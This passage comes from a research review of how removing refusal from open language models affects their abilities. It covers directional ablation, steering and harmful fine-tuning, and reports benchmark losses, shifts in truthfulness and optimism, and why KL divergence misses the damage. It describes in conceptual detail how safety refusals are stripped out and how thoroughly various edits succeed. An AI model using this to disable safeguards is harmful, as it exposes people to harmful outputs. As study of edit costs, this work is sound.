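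Some of the damage must go beyond format, because the same edit lowered Yi-1.5-9B's scores by 1.6 points on MMLU and 1.5 on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of which sentence best continues an everyday scene. Both falls are larger than chance would explain, but they are small compared with the 18.8-point fall. Rescoring the same solutions with a more lenient program would show how much of that fall was due to format.

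The claim about mathematics is also weaker than it looks. GSM8K has about three times the sampling error of the other two tests, so its scores would vary more even if the edits had no effect. Apart from the optimised edits of Yi-1.5-9B and DeepSeek-7B, every edit changed the GSM8K score by between −1.0 and +1.5 points, which is well within chance. GSM8K was also the only one of the three tests on which the models wrote out their working, so the vulnerable ability could be either mathematics or producing any long answer in which each step depends on the one before.

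### Why KL divergence missed the damage

An optimisation-based implementation is supposed to avoid harm by keeping KL divergence low, and Young treats a value below 0.1 as a sign of excellent preservation. Among the three models with full scores, the divergence gave the wrong ranking:

| Model, after the optimised edit | KL divergence | Change in GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.043 | −4.5 |
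| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.248 | −18.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.317 | −0.2 |

DeepSeek-7B had the lowest divergence of the eight models Young measured, yet it lost a tenth of its GSM8K score. Mistral-7B had the highest divergence of these three and lost almost none of its score. The edit changed predictions most in two other models, Qwen2.5-7B and StableLM-2-12B, which had far higher divergences of 1.646 and 1.605, but neither has benchmark scores.

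The mismatch between divergence and benchmark losses also appeared outside these three models, which makes it less likely to be an accident. In Arditi and colleagues' study, Qwen 7B had a divergence of 0.069 and lost 6.3 points on GSM8K, while Llama 2 13B had a higher divergence of 0.092 and lost only 0.3. Nguyen and colleagues found the opposite error in Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B, which had divergences of 1.806 and 0.742 but MMLU scores that changed by only 0.1 and 0.2 points. However, their test would have missed damage to written reasoning.

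This is probably because all these figures cover only the first token of a reply and leave out the reasoning that follows. They can also be high when an edit changes only the opening, for example from "Sure" to "Here".

Young's 2026 study tested whether first-token divergence predicts ability loss in 56 edited models. It had almost no correlation with the change in average ability (−0.03, where −1 would mean that higher divergence always went with a larger loss). Young also had each unedited model write full answers to 350 harmless prompts, then measured how much less probability each edited version assigned to the tokens in those answers. This whole-answer measure had a correlation of −0.48 with the change in ability. Every search had to keep first-token divergence under the same low cap, and a narrow range of values makes any correlation harder to detect. The first-token result therefore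 shows that a value under the cap doesn't guarantee that an edit preserved ability, but not that very high values are harmless.

Arditi and colleagues' figures fit this pattern. They measured how well each edited model predicted answers that its unedited version had written. The largest change was in Yi 34B, where the measure worsened from 0.191 to 0.259, followed by Gemma 2B and then Qwen 7B. Yi 34B and Qwen 7B are also the two models that lost a significant amount on MMLU. Gemma 2B could solve only 11% of the GSM8K problems before the edit, so that test could hardly have shown any damage.

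### Newer models

The 2026 study also has the best evidence on current open models. Young edited five pairs of older and newer models, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, and gave them five tests: GSM8K, a test of following instructions, two programming tests, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU on which the models wrote out their reasoning. A separate model judged how many of 972 harmful requests each one refused, so it is possible to compare the cost of an edit with what it achieved. For each of the newer models, these are the results of the standard directional edit that removed the most refusal, in per cent:

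| Model | Harmful requests refused | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.5 → 18.0 | 70.6 → 69.2 | 91.8 → 91.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (24B) | 73.6 → 4.0 | 64.8 → 64.9 | 93.6 → 94.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9 → 14.0 | 79.6 → 79.6 | 96.2 → 97.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89.3 → 40.4 | 85.6 → 86.1 | 96.6 → 96.4 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 84.1 → 41.7 | 64.7 → 64.1 | 89.2 → 89.2 |

In Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3.8-27B, the edit removed most refusals without measurably reducing reasoning ability. Across all 32 standard directional edits in the study, which covered old and new models, GSM8K scores changed by between -2.0 and +1.2 points. Changes of that size are within chance on the 500 GSM8K questions Young used.

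An ability score can make a failed edit look successful unless it is reported with a refusal rate. The simplest of those 32 edits, which deletes the plain difference between two averages, left Gemma 4 31B scoring 97.0% on GSM8K. But the model still refused 90.1% of harmful requests, slightly more than before the edit.

Young then tried a stronger edit on the Gemma and OLMo models. These models rescale each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, which restores some of the deleted direction, and the stronger edit corrects for that. On Gemma 4 31B, it cut refusals from 40.4% to 20.5%, but the average score on the five tests fell by 21.4 points. Accuracy fell from 92.7% to 39.7% on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and from 71.4% to 37.8% on MBPP, the other programming test. The MMLU-Pro score fell by 9.7 points, and the GSM8K score changed by no more than a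 point.

That is the largest loss in any of these studies, and testing only school mathematics would have missed it. It also suggests that mathematics is not always the first ability to suffer. The pattern was similar but milder in OLMo 2 32B. The stronger edit lowered its refusal rate by 3.1 points more than the standard edit did, and its scores on the two programming tests were 13.4 and 19.2 points lower than the unedited model's. First-token divergence was under the cap in both cases.

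Young also tested an optimised edit that adjusts each chosen weight matrix so that the model processes harmful requests more like harmless ones, without deleting a direction. On Gemma 4 31B, it reduced refusals to 0.6%. GSM8K rose by 0.4 points, MMLU-Pro fell by 0.4, and the programming scores fell by 6.7 and 4.2. Since this edit removed almost all of the model's refusals and kept most of its programming ability, it is less likely that Gemma 4 31B resists direction deletion because refusal and programming depend on the same directions. The same kind of edit caused larger losses in some other models. An older Mistral Small model lost 4.7 points on MMLU-Pro and 4.0 on GSM8K, and OLMo 2 32B lost 13.2 points on MBPP.

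Young's searches were short, and longer or better ones might do less damage for the same reduction in refusals. He also tested eight edited models that other people had released. Four of them refused less than his best version of the same model, and each of the four stayed within a point of its original's average ability. One of the four, a version of Qwen3.8-27B, refused 1.4% of harmful requests, compared with 14.0% for his.

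### Differences between families and sizes

Larger models seem to lose less in Arditi and colleagues' averages, but the pattern within families is irregular. Among the first-generation Qwen models, the 7-billion-parameter model lost 6.3 points on GSM8K, while the 1.8- and 14-billion-parameter models lost 0.3 and 1.0. In the 2026 study, the two smallest models lost no more than 1.8 points on GSM8K under any directional edit, about the same as the models several times their size.

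No model family lost much ability in every test, either. Qwen2.5-7B, the successor to the Qwen 7B that lost 6.3 points, changed by between −1.8 and +0.6 points under four directional edits. Yi-1.5-9B lost a quarter of its GSM8K score under one edit and nothing under two others. Mistral-7B lost less than a point under all three. The later Gemma models stand out more for being hard to edit than for losing ability. They kept much of their refusal under the standard directional edits, and Gemma 4 31B broke down when Young applied a stronger edit.

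A fair comparison between model families also has to account for how much refusal each one lost. For Llama 2, that depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. Arditi and colleagues' edited Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers 22.6% of the time with the default system prompt and 79.9% without it, compared with 74.8% for Qwen 7B. The 79.9% figure is the relevant one here because the ability tests left out the chat format, including the system prompt. The two edits therefore removed similar amounts of refusal, but Llama 2 7B lost only 0.4 points on GSM8K, while Qwen 7B lost 6.3. Part of the gap may arise because Llama 2 7B could solve only 23% of the problems before the edit, so its score had less room to fall.

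Comparisons across model sizes and generations have the same problem, because GSM8K is too hard for the weakest of these models and too easy for the strongest. Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B solve more than 96% of its problems. None of the four studies tested models on competition mathematics or GPQA. In the 2026 study, Young also switched off the newer models' option to reason at length before answering.

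## Is the cost larger for models that reason at length?

Models that reason at length probably lose more ability, but the evidence is limited. In the main study, reasoning models typically lost 5 to 30% of their original scores on hard tests after researchers deleted a refusal direction. Most chat models lost far less, but the main study used harder tests and a different kind of direction than the chat-model studies. In the closest comparison between a reasoning model and an ordinary model of the same size, the reasoning model did not lose more.

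### Four reasoning models on three hard tests

Yamaguchi and colleagues edited four models. Two were small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, one based on Llama and the other on Qwen. The third, Qwen3-8B, learned from a larger Qwen model, and OpenAI trained the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, with reinforcement learning. The researchers computed two refusal directions for each model and sorted the examples by whether the model had refused.

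The end-of-prompt direction comes from the few tokens between the user's request and the chain of thought, roughly where researchers look for the direction in chat models. The chain-of-thought direction comes from averaging over every token of the reasoning and comparing chains that always led to refusal with chains that always led to compliance.

The researchers deleted the chain-of-thought direction from four models and tested them on AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond and BIG-Bench Extra Hard Mini, a 460-question subset of the full test. The edited models did worse than the originals in 10 of the 12 model-test pairs, usually by 5 to 30% of the original score. By comparison, the 13 chat models that Arditi and colleagues tested lost an average of 0.8 points on GSM8K, less than 2% of the original score.

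Few of the 10 falls would be strong evidence alone. If a model scored 40% on GPQA Diamond before the edit, a 15% relative fall would be a drop of 6 points, to 34%, but two separate runs at that level have to differ by nearly 10 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. On AIME, the same relative fall would mean getting about 10 questions right instead of 12. The number of falls is better evidence than their size. If the edits had no effect, 10 or more falls in 12 comparisons would happen only about 2% of the time. So the edit probably reduced ability in at least some of the models, though not necessarily in all four.

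It is harder to attribute the larger loss to reasoning at length, because the model, the tests and the source of the direction all differ from those in the chat-model studies. Yamaguchi and colleagues didn't run the three tests with the end-of-prompt direction, which would have been the closer match. They also report no random-direction control, so some of the loss could come from any disturbance to a long computation.

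### How much refusal the edits removed

The edits seem to have removed less refusal from the models that reason at length, so more thorough removal doesn't seem to explain a larger loss of reasoning ability in those models. The researchers took 24 held-out prompts that all four unedited models refused and scored the edited models' answers from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance), counting unfinished answers as 0.

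| Model | Compliance, chain-of-thought direction | Compliance, end-of-prompt direction | Unfinished: unedited | Unfinished: chain-of-thought direction | Unfinished: end-of-prompt direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Llama 8B | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.3% | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Qwen 7B | 0.71 | 0.82 | 1.8% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.5% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
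| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.52 | 0.56 | 2.4% | 4.1% | 39.9% |

On the full held-out set of 487 prompts, the edits look more thorough. GPT-OSS-20B's refusal rate fell from 93.4% to 3.5% with the chain-of-thought direction, and none of the edited models refused more than about 10% of prompts. But this measure counts a prompt as refused only when its average score is below 0.4, so a prompt that the model refuses half the time counts as answered.

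Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that directional ablation is less reliable in reasoning models than in chat models. But they compare results across studies with different prompts and scoring, and results also vary a lot among chat models.

Some of the lost accuracy could come from unfinished answers. Some of GPT-OSS-20B's edited chains looped forever or turned into gibberish, and 40% never reached an answer when the edit used the end-of-prompt direction. The chain-of-thought direction, which the ability tests used, raised the unfinished share in every model, but by no more than 2.3 percentage points. Those figures are for harmful requests. Chains for competition problems can be much longer, which gives them more chances to hit the token limit.

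### The chain of thought helps decide whether to refuse

One reason to expect a larger cost is that part of the refusal mechanism is in the reasoning text. In Yamaguchi and colleagues' resampling experiment, holding the chain of thought fixed roughly halved the average standard deviation of compliance scores in the two distilled models, cut it by more than a third in Qwen3-8B and almost eliminated it in GPT-OSS-20B.

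Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated the two influences in the distilled Llama model. They took 100 harmful requests that the model always refused and steered it away from refusal by subtracting a multiple of the refusal direction from its activations:

| Steering | Chain of thought | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Original, kept fixed | 39% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
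| Yes | Rewritten under steering | 94% |
| No | Rewritten under steering | 48% |

The original reasoning chain weakened the edit's effect, since removing the chain raised compliance from 39% to 70%. A chain written under steering preserved about half of the effect after the steering stopped. So in this model, an edit works best when it also changes the reasoning text, which requires it to be active while the model reasons. If the same edit stays on while the model solves an equation, it could interfere with the reasoning over thousands of tokens.

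This result also complicates the claim that refusal in reasoning models is hard to remove. Steering with a freshly written chain of thought produced 94% compliance, while the same model scored 0.29 after Yamaguchi and colleagues deleted the end-of-prompt direction. The prompts and scoring differ, but much of the gap may come from the type of edit. Yang and colleagues didn't test reasoning ability, so we don't know how much their steering reduces it, if at all.

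Yamaguchi and colleagues also found that the cosine similarity between the chain-of-thought and end-of-prompt directions is generally low, and they infer that several directions contribute to refusal. Deleting one of two nearly perpendicular directions leaves the other almost unchanged, which could explain why so much refusal survived in some models.

### MMLU with full reasoning

The chat-model studies often scored MMLU from a single answer letter. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) instead let Qwen3 models write out their reasoning before answering, and deleted up to five refusal directions at a time. Qwen3-8B kept its MMLU score, but Qwen3-14B's score fell. Winninger says he cannot yet explain the drop, but suggests that his method may be at fault.

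The amount of refusal removed doesn't explain why only Qwen3-14B lost ability. With five directions deleted, it kept most of its refusal, giving harmful answers to only 19% of harmful requests. Qwen3-8B gave them to 73%, up from zero.

When Nguyen and colleagues deleted a single direction, neither model's score fell on MMLU, which they answered with a single letter. Perhaps the damage to Qwen3-14B shows up only when it has to write out its reasoning, but the two studies used different edits, and Winninger also rounded the weights to 4 bits. MMLU also requires little reasoning, so Qwen3-8B's steady score doesn't contradict the losses on harder tests.

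### A larger reasoning model

The largest reasoning model in these studies has 80 billion parameters. García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, steered Qwen models away from refusing politically sensitive questions about China, while trying to keep their refusals of harmful requests. They left reasoning on during the ability tests. They also tested two 4-billion-parameter models, one trained to reason at length and one ordinary chat model. These are the results for the method they judged best, in per cent:

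| Measure | 80B reasoning model | 4B reasoning model | 4B chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political questions refused | 92.4 → 23.8 | 81.5 → 34.7 | 89.1 → 32.6 |
| Harmful requests refused | 99 → 99 | 98 → 78 | 99 → 55 |
| GSM8K | 96.7 → 96.1 | 95.0 → 95.1 | 93.4 → 93.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 95.7 → 93.9 | 87.2 → 86.6 | 73.8 → 73.2 |
| MMLU-Pro engineering | 76.9 → 67.7 | 66.8 → 66.2 | 61.6 → 61.2 |
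| MMLU-Pro health | 75.1 → 75.3 | 67.1 → 67.5 | 67.2 → 66.1 |
| MMLU-Pro philosophy | 72.9 → 69.5 | 55.3 → 57.1 | 58.7 → 59.3 |

The 80-billion-parameter model lost 9.2 points on engineering. With 969 questions, that drop is more than four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. García-Ferrero and colleagues tried eight versions of the steering on this model. All eight lowered the engineering score, by 2.0 to 9.2 points, while six raised the health score. Engineering questions tend to need longer calculations than health questions, which suggests that the steering damages the model's ability to work through long problems more than its knowledge.

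The two small models come closest to a matched test of whether models that reason at length lose more ability. They are the same size and went through the same procedure, and neither lost a significant amount on any test. However, both still refused about a third of the political questions after the edit, and none of the tests was as hard as AIME. Steering against political refusals may also affect ability differently from deleting a direction for harmful requests in general.

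The small losses that Young found in newer models don't help much here, because he tested them with long reasoning switched off.

### Small errors over many steps

An edit could harm long reasoning more than short reasoning because small errors compound, even if refusal and reasoning have no special link. In the earlier example of a 200-step solution that a single slip ruins, a model that got each step right with probability 0.999 solved 82% of the problems. If an edit lowers that probability to 0.998, the model solves only 67% (0.998²⁰⁰).

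A test made of one-step questions would show a fall from 99.9% to 99.8%. Separate runs would need about 11,500 questions to distinguish that from chance. An eight-step problem, the longest kind in GSM8K, would show a fall from 99.2% to 98.4%. That 0.8-point loss happens to equal the average GSM8K loss in Arditi and colleagues' chat models, while the 200-step loss is 18% in relative terms, well inside the range for reasoning models. So the same small damage at each step could produce both results. In general, if the chance of a slip rises by a small amount Δ, then over n steps

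success after ≈ success before × e^(−nΔ)

Real reasoning models check their work, which weakens the effect. If the model catches 90% of its errors, success falls only from 98% to 96%. But an edit might also damage the checking. If the edited model catches 80% of its errors instead of 90%, success falls to 92%.

This explanation fits Young's finding that ability loss tracked divergence over whole answers rather than at the first token. It also fits the 80-billion-parameter model's results, which fell in engineering but barely changed on GSM8K. However, nobody has directly measured how often an edited model slips.

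### Reasoning content in the direction

Another possibility is that the chain-of-thought direction contains more than refusal. Chains that lead to refusal contain discussion of rules and the user's motives, while chains that lead to compliance contain recalled facts and plans for the answer. Yang and colleagues noticed this kind of contrast when reading some of their model's chains but didn't check it systematically. Subtracting the average for one kind of chain from the average for the other would then produce a direction that mixes refusal with the difference between deliberating about a request and working on it.

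A two-dimensional example shows what deleting such a mixture could do. Let the first number in each vector measure refusal and the second measure work on the task. The estimated direction is r = (0.8, −0.6), so it points towards refusal and away from work. On a mathematics problem, the activation is x = (0, 5), with no refusal in it. Then r·x = −3, and deletion gives

x′ = (0, 5) + 3 × (0.8, −0.6) = (2.4, 3.2)

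The edit removed over a third of the component for work and added one for refusal. This would also help explain why the two directions have low similarity. If this is right, the end-of-prompt direction, which the model computes before writing any reasoning, should do less harm. But in GPT-OSS-20B that direction left 40% of chains unfinished, so it isn't harmless in every model.

### Shared representations

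Yamaguchi and colleagues favour the explanation that refusal and general ability are partly entangled in reasoning models. This is plausible for GPT-OSS-20B, which learned to apply safety policies in the same chains of thought it uses for everything else. The distilled models learned both refusal and reasoning by imitating DeepSeek-R1's text, and the same opening sentences pushed both of them towards similar outcomes.

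There is also some evidence against it. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that the refusal signal in GPT-OSS-20B lies among the tenth of the model's dimensions whose activations vary least. A component that hardly varies can't carry much information about a mathematics problem, although later layers might still depend on its usual value. And if Qwen3-8B can lose most of its refusals and keep its MMLU score with full reasoning, whatever refusal and reasoning share isn't needed for questions as hard as MMLU's.

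### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Noise is the easiest explanation to test. A study could use repeated runs, paired comparisons and several years of AIME problems, and count unfinished answers separately. Any loss that remained after these checks would be worth explaining.

Researchers could check whether the chain-of-thought direction carries reasoning content by running the same tests with the end-of-prompt direction and with random edits of matched size. If only the chain-of-thought edit harms reasoning, and it removes no more refusal than the end-of-prompt edit, the likely cause is content other than refusal in the average used to compute its direction.

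Qwen3 models can answer with reasoning on or off, so the same edited weights could be tested both ways. A better test would use one kind of problem with an adjustable number of steps, such as long sums. If errors compound, the relative loss should be tiny for short problems and grow with length according to the formula. If the relative loss is just as large for short problems, the edit has damaged an ability that every problem requires, as shared representations would predict.

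The slip rate can also be measured directly by having the unedited model write correct partial solutions and the edited model add only the next step to each. Sixty solutions of 200 steps each would give 12,000 steps to test, about enough to detect a fall in per-step accuracy from 0.999 to 0.998. If the measured slip rate, compounded over all the steps, accounts for the whole loss on full solutions, no other explanation is needed. A larger loss would mean that the edit also harms abilities that a single step doesn't use, such as planning or noticing an earlier mistake.

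## If test scores hold, does anything else change?

Directional ablation can change a model's answers even when its MMLU and GSM8K scores hardly move. Edited models repeatedly score a few points lower on TruthfulQA. In a study of stock market calls, two edited models were more optimistic than the originals when given the same evidence.

### The fall on TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA has 817 questions whose popular answer is false. One is "What happens if you swallow chewing gum?" The popular answer is that it takes seven years to digest, but it passes through the digestive system. In the multiple-choice form that Arditi and colleagues used, each question has several true and false answers. The score is the share of the model's probability that falls on the true ones, so the model doesn't write any reasoning.

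Scores fell in all 13 models tested. Yi 34B went from 55.4% to 51.9%, Gemma 7B from 47.1% to 44.7%, Llama 3 70B from 61.8% to 59.5% and Qwen 72B from 56.4% to 55.0%. Any one of these four drops could be due to chance if we treat the runs before and after the edit as independent samples. But if the edit had no effect and the models' results were independent of each other, all 13 scores would fall only about once in 8,000 tries.

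Arditi and colleagues suggest that the test includes questions close to subjects that models refuse to discuss. Its categories include misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, and one of their examples is a question about UFOs. If they are right, the score fell partly because of the edit's intended effect, which the test was not designed to measure.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found the same fall in seven models. They also tried a direction chosen by optimisation, with a penalty for changing the model's answers to harmless requests. The TruthfulQA scores, in per cent, were:

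| Model | Unedited | Usual direction deleted | Optimised direction deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 46.5 | 42.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.1 | 58.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 |

Scores fell by an average of 5.6 points when researchers deleted the usual direction and 3.1 points when they deleted the optimised one. Wollschläger and colleagues report that the optimised direction reduced the fall by 40% averaged over the models, with a range from 10% in Qwen2.5 3B to 61% in Qwen2.5 14B. Deleting either direction was about equally effective at removing refusal, so at least some of the fall comes from how researchers choose the direction. Every model still scored below its original level with the optimised direction deleted.

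Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Different Paths to Harmful Compliance*, also report lower TruthfulQA scores after editing, with falls from 62.9% to 60.2% in a Qwen2.5 model and from 55.0% to 50.8% in a Llama 3.1 model. The same edits changed scores on GSM8K, GPQA and a test of competition mathematics by less than 2 points. Nanfack, Belilovsky and Dohmatob (2026), in *Efficient Refusal Ablation in LLM through Optimal Transport*, report a 2.2-point fall on TruthfulQA in Llama 2 13B, but they used a different kind of edit that also lowered the GSM8K score by 6.6 points.

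Scores on non-reasoning tests other than TruthfulQA also changed. In Kabir and Tiganj's Qwen model, accuracy on ToxiGen, a test of telling hateful statements from harmless ones, fell from 83.4% to 68.4%. That model also became less likely to judge that harmful requests broke a safety policy. The Llama model lost only 1.9 points on ToxiGen, and its judgements of harmful requests barely changed.

### Lost knowledge or a changed disposition

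A lower TruthfulQA score could mean that the edit removed an ability or that it changed a disposition. An ability is what a model can do when the prompt draws it out, and a disposition is what it tends to do when several responses are possible. For example, the edit may have erased the fact that swallowed chewing gum passes through the gut, or the model may still have that fact but repeat the myth that gum stays in the stomach more often than before.

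The multiple-choice score can't separate these readings, and patterns in the answer options can also reveal the correct answer. *What abliteration actually costs and why KL won't tell you*, an online post from July 2026, describes earlier work by Turner and Kurzeja, who used such patterns to get about two-thirds of the answers right without looking at the questions. For example, one question asks what happens if you stare at your own reflection in a lake, and several of the false options involve falling in or drowning. Those options imply one another, so none of them can be the only correct answer, and the odd one out ("nothing happens") is right. TruthfulQA's creators later recommended a version with one true and one false answer per question, which removes this clue.

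Among these sources, only the post tests the two readings directly. It compares each model's answers on the two-option version with the accuracy of a linear probe, a simple classifier that labels statements true or false using only the model's activations. If the edit had erased knowledge, the probe should have become less accurate. In a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy hardly changed (87.3% before, 86.7% after), but the share of questions on which the model favoured the true answer fell from 49.9% to 46.3%. The length, word frequency and fluency of the answers explained almost none of the shift. A Llama 3.1 model showed the same pattern. In a Yi model and in Gemma 2 9B, neither measure changed significantly.

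The effect was larger when the models wrote their own answers. The share of questions on which the Qwen model stated at least one falsehood rose from 18.6% to 30.6%. Its answers went from truthful to false on 115 questions and from false to truthful on only 20. The rise was smaller in Llama, from 42.2% to 47.7%, and Gemma again didn't change. Many of the new falsehoods were invented details. When asked who composed the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", the unedited Qwen model answered that the tune has no recorded composer, while the edited one named a composer.

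This suggests that the edit changed the model's disposition, at least in Qwen and Llama, but it isn't conclusive. A probe can find information in the activations that the rest of the model no longer uses, so the edit might have damaged the model's ability to use what it knows when it answers. One way to check would be to warn the edited model that popular answers may be wrong and see whether its accuracy recovers. The post also tested only one edit per model. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected it under a rule against text written with language models, so its figures deserve more caution than those of the other studies.

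The composer example suggests that an edit can make a model state more falsehoods without changing what it knows. A model that answers "nobody knows" states nothing false, so it will state more falsehoods if the edit makes it less likely to decline. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) offers some support, with evidence that refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety partly share a direction.

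Gemma 2 9B fell 8.3 points in Wollschläger and colleagues' table, the most of any model, but the post reported no effect in either format. The flawed multiple-choice options could explain the discrepancy, but so could differences between the two edits. Scoring the same edited model in all three formats would settle which explanation is right.

### 21,600 stock market calls

TruthfulQA questions have correct answers, but Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, chose a task on which he expected no model to do better than chance, so that any consistent difference between an edited model and its original would reflect disposition. Each model played the research director of an investment fund and predicted whether a stock would rise or fall over the coming week. It read four analysts' briefs and the transcript of a debate, then gave its prediction, its reasons, a confidence between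 0 and 1, and one sentence arguing against its own decision.

Fafuła tested Gemma 4 26B, Qwen3 30B and an abliterated version of each. The same developer made both abliterated versions, and all four models received identical text. The calls covered 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks from March to July 2026. Each model made every call five times, for a total of 60 × 18 × 5 = 5,400 decisions. The two unedited models never refused in their combined 10,800 decisions, so the edit had no refusals to remove here.

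Fafuła registered three predictions before collecting the data, and only one held up as planned. He predicted that the edited models would call "up" more often, and they did, by 12.2 percentage points in Gemma (95% interval 8.5 to 16.0) and 7.4 in Qwen (5.0 to 9.7). Both versions of each model read the same evidence, and the gap appeared in falling weeks (9.0 points in Gemma, 10.3 in Qwen) as well as rising ones (13.8 and 5.9), so the rising market alone doesn't explain it.

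He also predicted that the unedited models would more often give a confidence of 0.45 or less. Almost no decisions by any model had confidence that low, so the data didn't confirm this. Finally, he predicted that the edited models would express less doubt when arguing against their own decisions. He had planned to test this with a list of doubt words fixed before the run, but he drew up the list afterward, so he treats the result as exploratory.

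The other findings are exploratory too, so they are better treated as ideas for the next study:

| Change after the edit | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence (0 to 1) | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Length of the argument against its own call (words) | +4.0 | +7.4 |
| Uncertainty words per 100 words of that argument | 3.68 → 2.73 | 3.46 → 1.29 |
| Words such as "although" and "despite", per 100 | 0.79 → 2.18 | 1.29 → 2.28 |

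Fafuła emphasizes that confidence moved in opposite directions in the two models. He argues that it should have risen in both if removing refusal simply made models less inhibited. But Gemma's average confidence fell by less than a hundredth of the scale, which is weak evidence of a reversal. The better evidence is that the share of its decisions with a confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16% to 30%, but he chose that threshold after seeing the data. Gemma's lower confidence also didn't make its answers less consistent. All four models gave the same answer in 91 to 95% of repeated calls.

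Fafuła took unusual care to compare like with like. When he noticed that the edited Gemma model came with an outdated conversation template that garbled its instructions, he threw out all 5,400 of its decisions and collected them again. An earlier pilot had compared two models compressed in different ways, and its main finding was that the edit removes doubt. That finding didn't hold for Gemma's stated confidence in the clean comparison.

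The study has no random-direction control, so it can't show that the optimism comes from deleting refusal in particular. General damage to a model could easily push its answers one way, though Fafuła argues that it would produce noise instead of a consistent shift. Both edited models came from one developer, whose exact procedure isn't public. All the decisions were in Polish and in a single role. As Fafuła points out, the models may have become more positive or agreeable in general, which a test outside finance could check.

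### Optimism without skill

None of the four models beat buying and holding the stocks. The edited Gemma model seemed to do better than the original when the market rose. On the 20 largest companies, its calls gained an average of 0.57% in rising weeks, while the original's calls lost 0.04%. In falling weeks, the edited model's calls lost 0.61% and the original's gained 0.05%.

A little arithmetic shows how optimism can look like skill. Suppose a model's calls are unrelated to what happens next. If it calls "up" a proportion u of the time, and stocks rise a proportion p of the time, the share of correct calls is

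accuracy = pu + (1 − p)(1 − u)

If the share of "up" calls, u, increases by Δu, accuracy changes by (2p − 1)Δu, where p is the share of the time that stocks rise. When stocks rise exactly half the time, accuracy stays the same however many more "up" calls the model makes. When they rise 60% of the time, a 12.2-point increase in "up" calls adds 0.2 × 12.2 = 2.4 points of accuracy without any better judgement. When they rise 40% of the time, the same increase lowers accuracy by 2.4 points.

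The study also can't show whether the edit damaged reasoning, because the original models had no forecasting skill to lose. An edited model could have reasoned worse about the briefs without making worse calls. Fafuła checked whether the models still followed instructions. The two Qwen versions did equally well, so a failure to follow instructions doesn't explain Qwen's optimism. Gemma did slightly worse after the edit, with the share of its answers that named a specific price or level at which it would change its call falling from 95% to 85%. These checks don't test multi-step reasoning, and the Qwen model was a version that answers without a long chain of thought.

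A change in disposition could still affect reasoning indirectly. A model that settles on an answer more readily might check its work less, which would lower its accuracy on long problems even if it could do each step as well as before. Nobody has tested this in an edited model.

Ablation can therefore leave a model's ability intact but change its judgement. Each GSM8K question has one right answer, and admitting doubt earns no credit, so the benchmark can't show whether a model has become more optimistic or more likely to invent a composer. This matters to evaluators who use an edited model as a stand-in for the original. If its mathematics and science scores have held, they are a reasonable guide to what the original can do, but its forecasts, stated confidence and honesty may not be.

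## What does fine-tuning on harmful examples cost?

Fine-tuning a chat model on harmful examples usually lowers its scores on standard tests by between zero and about nine points, though in one extreme case the drop was 41 points. The size of the drop seems to depend more on the training method than on the harmful content, because training on harmless data can lower scores just as much. Fine-tuning probably lowers ordinary chat models' scores slightly more than deleting the refusal direction does, but none of the studies below compared the two edits on the same models with equal amounts of refusal removed.

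### Why the cost is hard to predict

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reduce a quantity called the loss:

loss = −Σ ln p(next token of the example answer)

The sum covers only the training examples, so if a change to the weights ruins the model's algebra, the training loss doesn't rise unless the examples contain algebra. When training on new material overwrites weights that an old skill depends on, the model can lose some or all of that skill, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Fraser and colleagues consider this a possible reason why harmless fine-tuning weakens refusal, and the same process could weaken reasoning.

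Many of these studies use low-rank fine-tuning, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W, the new matrix is

W′ = W + BA

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it has 16.8 million entries. With a rank of 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so together they have only 65,536 entries, or 0.4% as many. Directional ablation has the same form, since it subtracts r(rᵀW) from W, a correction of rank one. The difference is that a formula sets the ablation's correction and the training data sets LoRA's.

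A low-rank correction can still be damaging, because rank limits the number of directions in which the correction can change the output, not the size of the change. But fine-tuning could also be more selective than ablation. For an input x, LoRA adds B(Ax) to the output, which is zero if x is orthogonal to every row of A. Training could therefore find a correction that changes the output for harmful requests but not for equations, although the loss doesn't penalize changes to the output for equations.

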